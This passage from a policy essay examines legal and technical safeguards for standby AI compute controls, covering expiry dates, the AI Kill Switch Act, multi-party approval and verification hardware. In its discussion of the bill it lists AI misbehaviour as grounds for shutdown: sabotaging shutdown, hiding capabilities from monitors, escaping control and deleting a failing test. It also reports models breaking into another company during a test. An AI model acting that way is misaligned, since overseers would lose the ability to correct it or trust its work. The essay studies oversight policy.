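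Owners could also influence when the controls are triggered. A law might let officials suspend training when experts find a serious danger, but many of the qualified experts would be current or former employees of the companies concerned. A company might argue that its own results were harmless and that a competitor's were alarming. Officials listened when Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned them about Fable 5, and a rival would have had fewer reasons to hesitate before giving such a warning.

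According to Axios, Altman has told the White House that the government, not any one company, should hold the tools for pacing and decide whether to use them. Under that arrangement, a company could not activate the controls itself, but it could still supply the evidence on which the government acted and call the officials who had to interpret it.

Resistance from large owners would prevent some mistaken halts as well as some warranted ones. Even if halts are rarely justified, it would be a poor safeguard, because the companies would oppose a halt based on what it cost them and not on how dangerous AI had become.

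### A brake that reassures people

Standby controls could also make a pause less likely by reassuring voters that the government has AI under control. A legislator who voted for a registry can tell worried constituents that Congress has acted, even though a registry does not restrict anyone.

Climate researchers have studied a similar fear for years. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Critics worry that people who learn about it will see less need to cut emissions. This is a form of moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people who have insured a house against fire may take less care to prevent one.

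Experiments on whether geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions have had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) review the main ones in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*. Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, though the size of the effect depended on how geoengineering was described. Cherry and colleagues found that it increased support for a carbon tax, and Merk and colleagues found that it made Germans more willing to pay for emission cuts. Fairbrother found no effect on people's willingness to pay taxes. In a game about a climate disaster, people who played citizens did not reduce their efforts to prevent it when geoengineering was available, but people who played policymakers partly expected them to.

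Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo thought that differences in method might explain some of the disagreement, so they ran a larger experiment with 2,284 Americans. They hid its purpose by asking everyone to read three short texts on different subjects, including abortion and gene editing. The last text was about solar geoengineering for one group, ordinary ways to limit climate change for another, and racism for a third. Participants earned a little money by answering questions about the texts and could then give some of it to climate charities. The researchers also recorded whether participants clicked on links to climate petitions, supported a carbon tax or planned to reduce their own emissions.

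Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of this, and further tests suggested that the researchers had not missed a large effect. The study is probably stronger evidence than most earlier ones because it measured donations as well as opinions and compared geoengineering with other climate news. But it covers only what people did a few minutes after reading a short text, not how they would behave after years of hearing that a solution was ready.

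Public opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, an online discussion of a similar experiment, Corry (2025) doubts that public opinion decides whether geoengineering delays emission cuts. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* says that most studies find little effect on the public, but warns that politicians might use cheap geoengineering as a reason to weaken climate policy, and that fossil fuel interests might exaggerate its potential.

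The same could happen with AI. A company that wanted to train a risky model could point to the registry and argue that the government could step in if anything went wrong. Officials who would rather not confront the industry might accept this argument, even if the public did not feel reassured.

The effect may be weaker for AI than for the climate. Solar geoengineering would lower temperatures, so a person could reasonably think it made some emission cuts less urgent. A registry does not make AI any safer until someone uses it to enforce a restriction. People who understand this have no reason to relax, but they may be a minority if supporters keep calling the registry a brake.

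The AI companies' old promises to stop if necessary may have reassured some people too, but after the July incidents Sanders and Casar used them to argue for a compulsory pause. Reassurance may therefore last only until something goes wrong, and that would be a late point to lose it if the first serious accident were also the worst.

The earlier example can be extended to show how strong these effects would have to be. Suppose that without the control, officials would order a warranted halt 25 percent of the time and could enforce 40 percent of those orders, which gives the 10 percent chance of success assumed before. With the control, they would order one 62.5 percent of the time and could enforce 80 percent of the orders, which gives the assumed 50 percent. Now suppose that lobbying and reassurance make officials less willing to act. If m is still 0.05, the control stops being worthwhile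 once they would order a warranted halt less than about 49 percent of the time. Below 12.5 percent, the control would make a warranted halt less likely and so lead away from a pause, even though it doubled the share of orders they could enforce.

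## Whether legal and technical limits can keep the controls on standby

A legislature can write limits into a compute law before anyone builds the controls. In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* advised governments to exempt small-scale computing, protect privacy, use compute controls only where they have good reason to act before any harm occurs, regularly review which hardware the controls cover, and give companies legal protection against abuse. These recommendations were broad, but the bills and prototypes of 2025 and 2026 are specific enough to examine in detail.

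### A legal limit on purpose

A purpose limit specifies what officials may use a control for. For example, a law might let them search a chip registry only to carry out a suspension order, and forbid them to share it with customs or trade officials. This mainly guards against repurposing, but a later legislature can lift the limit, as Congress did with census confidentiality in 1942.

Some limits last much longer. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 forbids federal officials to make rules that set up a registry of guns or gun owners, or that move dealers' sales records into a government facility. It is still in force after forty years and many mass shootings. To trace a gun for police, federal officials contact the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the dealer, who looks up the buyer. Dealers who close must send their records to the government. It now has hundreds of millions of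 these records, but staff can't search the scanned pages by the owner's name.

In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that in two of the four gun-data systems it examined, officials had not always followed a related ban on centralizing dealers' records. The 1986 law that forbade one registry also barred civilians from owning newly made machine guns, and officials enforce that ban with another federal register, which dates from 1934.

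The ban has probably lasted partly because gun owners are numerous and well organized. Breaking it would also be hard to hide, because officials would have to spend money and years building what it forbids. A rule about how officials may search an existing chip registry would be easier to break, since a search takes a minute and could be kept secret within the agency.

Congress could copy the 1986 law more closely by leaving the records with chipmakers and cloud companies and letting officials ask about one chip at a time. That would work for a smuggling investigation but would be nearly useless for a halt, because officials would have to start compiling the full list after the crisis had begun.

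### An expiry date

Congress can put an expiry date on the law, so that it has to decide whether to keep the controls, or on each order, so that a halt ends unless someone renews it. Either can prevent a measure from lasting after the reason for it has gone, but only if renewal isn't automatic. Congress let the assault weapons ban lapse in 2004. In March 2020, it did the same with section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. But it extended Nixon's power to control prices three times in a few months.

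Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to end emergencies that had no time limit. A Senate committee had found four still in force, the oldest declared when Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and both houses of Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it. Originally, the two houses could end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature.

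The Supreme Court removed that option in 1983, when it ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can't overturn executive decisions with votes that bypass the president. Congress amended the Act two years later, and it can now end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. A president who wants to keep an emergency therefore needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the required two-thirds.

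A president can renew an emergency with little more than a published notice. More than forty emergencies are in force, and presidents have kept one going since the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

The same ruling means that a compute law can't let either house block activation, as the gasoline-rationing law did. But the law could make a halt expire unless Congress votes to continue it, which would let a majority in either house end the halt by withholding approval. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee proposed in 2019, would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them.

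This would protect against an indefinite halt much better than annual renewal does. It would also make American promises less credible, because China might hesitate to stop its own training in return for a halt that could end within a month if the Senate failed to vote.

A short expiry date on the law itself would discourage companies from preparing. The Chip Security Act gives companies up to four years to adopt its strongest tracking mechanisms, so if it expired after three, they might never build them.

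### The AI Kill Switch Act as a written trigger

A written trigger states who may activate a control and on what grounds. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a detailed example. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure.

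The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A company with 100,000 H100s would reach that in three weeks. If the price fell to $1 an hour, $100 million would buy twice as much computing, and more powerful models would fall outside the law. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which would let officials correct for falling prices but also extend the law to more companies without asking Congress.

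Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with an instruction to shut it down.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
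- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no date or condition for the order to end.

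Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The larger fine is heavy for a company near the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns about $82 million a day and could afford the fine, although the government could also take it to court.

Some of the grounds are much narrower than others. Officials can count deaths, but the ground covering AI that pursues unintended goals arguably includes an agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code. A court would probably strike down a shutdown over one deleted test, because the order would have to be proportionate. Still, a determined Secretary could find a qualifying incident at almost any large AI company.

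The bill might not have covered the breach that drew attention to it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that the test ended once the models began attacking another company. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws, as work in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment.

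None of the powers the bill lists stops a company from training a new model, so the bill is also not in itself a trigger for a halt. But the list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might argue that stopping a training run was a proportionate response, and a court would have to decide. Even without such an order, shutting down a model that writes most of a company's code would slow work on the next one.

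The bill would still limit officials considerably more than open-ended discretion would. The government would have to identify an incident, explain itself to Congress and defend the decision in court. The June letter to Anthropic gave no specifics, and under the 1970 price-control law Nixon had only to judge what was appropriate. But the bill would not have replaced the June letter, because a jailbreak that has caused no damage does not clearly fit any of the four grounds. Officials worried about such a jailbreak would still use export controls.

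Safety groups praised the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be chair of the House Democratic caucus.

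### Requiring several parties to agree

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that systems for checking compliance could centralize power. They advise particular caution with devices that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Requiring two approvers works only if they are independent. Two cabinet secretaries would not be, because the same president can dismiss either of them. A judge is harder to pressure but would depend heavily on the government's account of the danger. Under an international agreement, the second approver might be a rival government, which could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

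The effect also depends on the second approver's judgment. In the illustrative formula, m is the added chance of an unwarranted halt. Suppose one second approver agrees to 80 percent of warranted halts and 40 percent of unwarranted ones, while another blocks half of all halts at random.

| Who must approve | Net value if m = 0.05 | Net value if m = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| One official | +1.10 | −0.70 |
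| The official and a second approver with good judgment | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| The official and a second approver who blocks half at random | −0.95 | −1.85 |

Even a second approver with good judgment helps only when unwarranted halts are a serious risk. If they are unlikely, the approver prevents too few of them to make up for the warranted halts that are lost. Blocking halts at random makes the control worse whether or not unwarranted halts are likely. Making a halt harder to order is therefore useful only if it stops unwarranted halts much more often than warranted ones.

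### Conditions for starting and ending a halt

A published condition for starting a halt makes it harder for officials to order one for political reasons. A condition for ending the halt addresses Matthew Barnett's worry that governments will keep extending a pause.

Agreeing that there should be conditions is easier than writing them. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* presents its treaty as a way to address existential risk without unnecessarily obstructing AI development now. A reader objected that the treaty leaves the crucial details for AI safety institutes to work out later. The criticism is fair if legislators have to vote before those details are settled, since they would not know what they were agreeing to.

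Gasoline rationing had a clear condition, a 20 percent shortage, because officials could measure fuel. An AI law could similarly allow a halt when a model scores above a set limit on a published test of dangerous abilities. But a company might train its models to score just below the limit, and tests might miss an unexpected danger. A general clause for unforeseen dangers would fix the second problem, but it would restore much of the discretion that the condition was meant to remove.

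Ending a halt is harder still, because it may never end if the law requires proof of safety, while a fixed end date may lift it before the danger has passed. The law could instead require officials to publish new evidence every 90 days and persuade an independent assessor that the danger continues. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to extend the halt and give companies some idea of what they need to fix.

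### A ban on remote shutdown features

A chip that its maker or a government can switch off remotely would make a halt very easy to carry out, but it would also give hackers and hostile states a target. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety, in *The Chip Security Act*, agrees with the slogan and argues that the Chip Security Act explicitly forbids these features.

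A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require features that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause means the Act can't be read as an instruction to require kill switches. It does not clearly stop Commerce from requiring them under another law, and it does not stop companies from adding them voluntarily.

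In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticized a version of the act that would have officials assess whether chips needed further mechanisms. These might check what a chip was computing, slow it down or switch it off. Legislators who want to ban such requirements outright would have to write that no agency may impose them under any law.

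A ban would reduce readiness only slightly inside the United States, because officials can cut the power to a large data center. It would reduce readiness more for chips abroad. If the company in the example kept 20,000 of its chips in a country that refused to cooperate, the American government could not stop them directly. The ban would also rule out the licensed chips in PauseAI's pause button.

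### Checking a fact without seeing the data

Legal limits restrict what officials may do with information, but it is safer if they never receive it, because a later Congress can repeal a confidentiality rule. Engineers are therefore trying to develop ways for an inspector to confirm one fact, such as that a data center is only serving customers, without seeing the models or the customers' data.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing. One uses security features in the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle provide evidence on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The checks would apply only to uses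 of thousands of chips over several months, which would exempt most small companies.

In July 2025, the methods that relied on people needed relatively little preparation, but the technical methods still had unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

Three papers from 2026 illustrate that progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that sits on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It records a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A separate, secure cluster can later check the original data against the hashes and rerun the work without showing the data to the inspector. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret training, but it does not directly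 prevent the training. The design also does not resolve how to find hidden transmitters inside the building.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check whether an answer came from the model the company says it used. The company first commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it can reveal some later but can't change them. For each answer, it also commits to the values the model calculated in producing it. The checker picks a random path from the output back to the input and asks to see only the numbers needed to check that path. If the company used another model, some of those numbers may not match. The method assumes that the commitment to the correct weights is sound, and it doesn't show what other models the company is running.

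*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for a client to check a company's fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company records the work in blocks, and the client reruns some of them inside protected hardware. The results only have to match approximately, because different chips round numbers differently. This tolerance makes the method practical on ordinary equipment, but a government that wanted to cheat might look for ways to hide work within it.

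Some of this now exists as hardware. In August, Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers was working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that intercepts network traffic and reruns work on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures.

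Both firms would benefit from demand for verification, so the published failures will be more informative than the firms' optimism. A few racks are also very different from a data center with 100,000 chips, especially one whose owner wants to cheat.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this. Under its plan, the US and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could use the companies' existing monitoring systems to check detailed limits, such as a ban on letting AI do AI research unsupervised.

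This would be the quickest way to see how companies use compute, but it would give up almost all confidentiality. The article replies that rival states can already steal most of these secrets. Even if they can, a secret that spies might steal is different from one that a company has to hand over. The same access would let a government watch its own companies' plans, so the repurposing risk would be much greater than with a registry.

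### Restraint and readiness

A control that is hard to activate is closer to neutral because it has less effect on what governments are likely to do. But like gasoline rationing, it may take too long to activate in an emergency.

Strict limits can also lead officials to use other powers. In 1978, Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, together with the criminal wiretap laws, the only legal means of electronic surveillance inside the United States. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration secretly authorized some surveillance without the warrants the Act required. A president who found a compute law too slow could similarly turn to export controls. A strict trigger therefore protects companies only if Congress also narrows the older powers and courts enforce the limits.

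One compromise is to make it easy to stop a training run briefly but hard to stop it for long. A single official might be able to suspend a run for 14 days, after which the order would lapse unless a court and Congress extended it. The official could not issue a second order on the same evidence. A mistaken order would then delay a company by two weeks, and a justified one would give others time to examine the evidence. But two weeks may be too short to judge a new kind of danger, and Congress might approve extensions as routinely as presidents renew national emergencies.

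Few of the safeguards do much about entrenchment, which depends more on whom the controls cover than on how officials activate them.

| Safeguard | Induced use | Repurposing | Entrenchment | Cost in readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit on purpose | Little effect | Strong while the law lasts | Can stop officials from using records to favor companies | Low, unless it forbids a central list |
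| Expiry date | Strong if a halt lapses without a vote, weak if the president can renew it | Forces a regular review | Gives small companies a chance to seek changes | Discourages long-term investment and makes promises to other countries less credible |
| Several parties must approve | Strong if they are independent and judge well | Prevents misuse of orders, but not of records | Helps if no approver depends on the industry | Delay, and some warranted halts blocked |
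| Published conditions for starting and ending | Limits political use and indefinite extension | Narrows the excuses for an order | Large companies may influence the conditions | May miss an unexpected danger |
| Ban on remote shutdown features | Makes a halt slower and more visible | Removes one means of pressure on companies | Little effect | Low at home, high for chips abroad |
| Verification that hides the underlying data | May make a halt more likely by making agreements easier to check | Strong if the technology works | Protects trade secrets, but equipment may cost small companies more | Years of development, compared with human inspectors |
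| Exemption for small owners | Little effect | Keeps their records out of the system | Strong | Leaves small clusters unmonitored |
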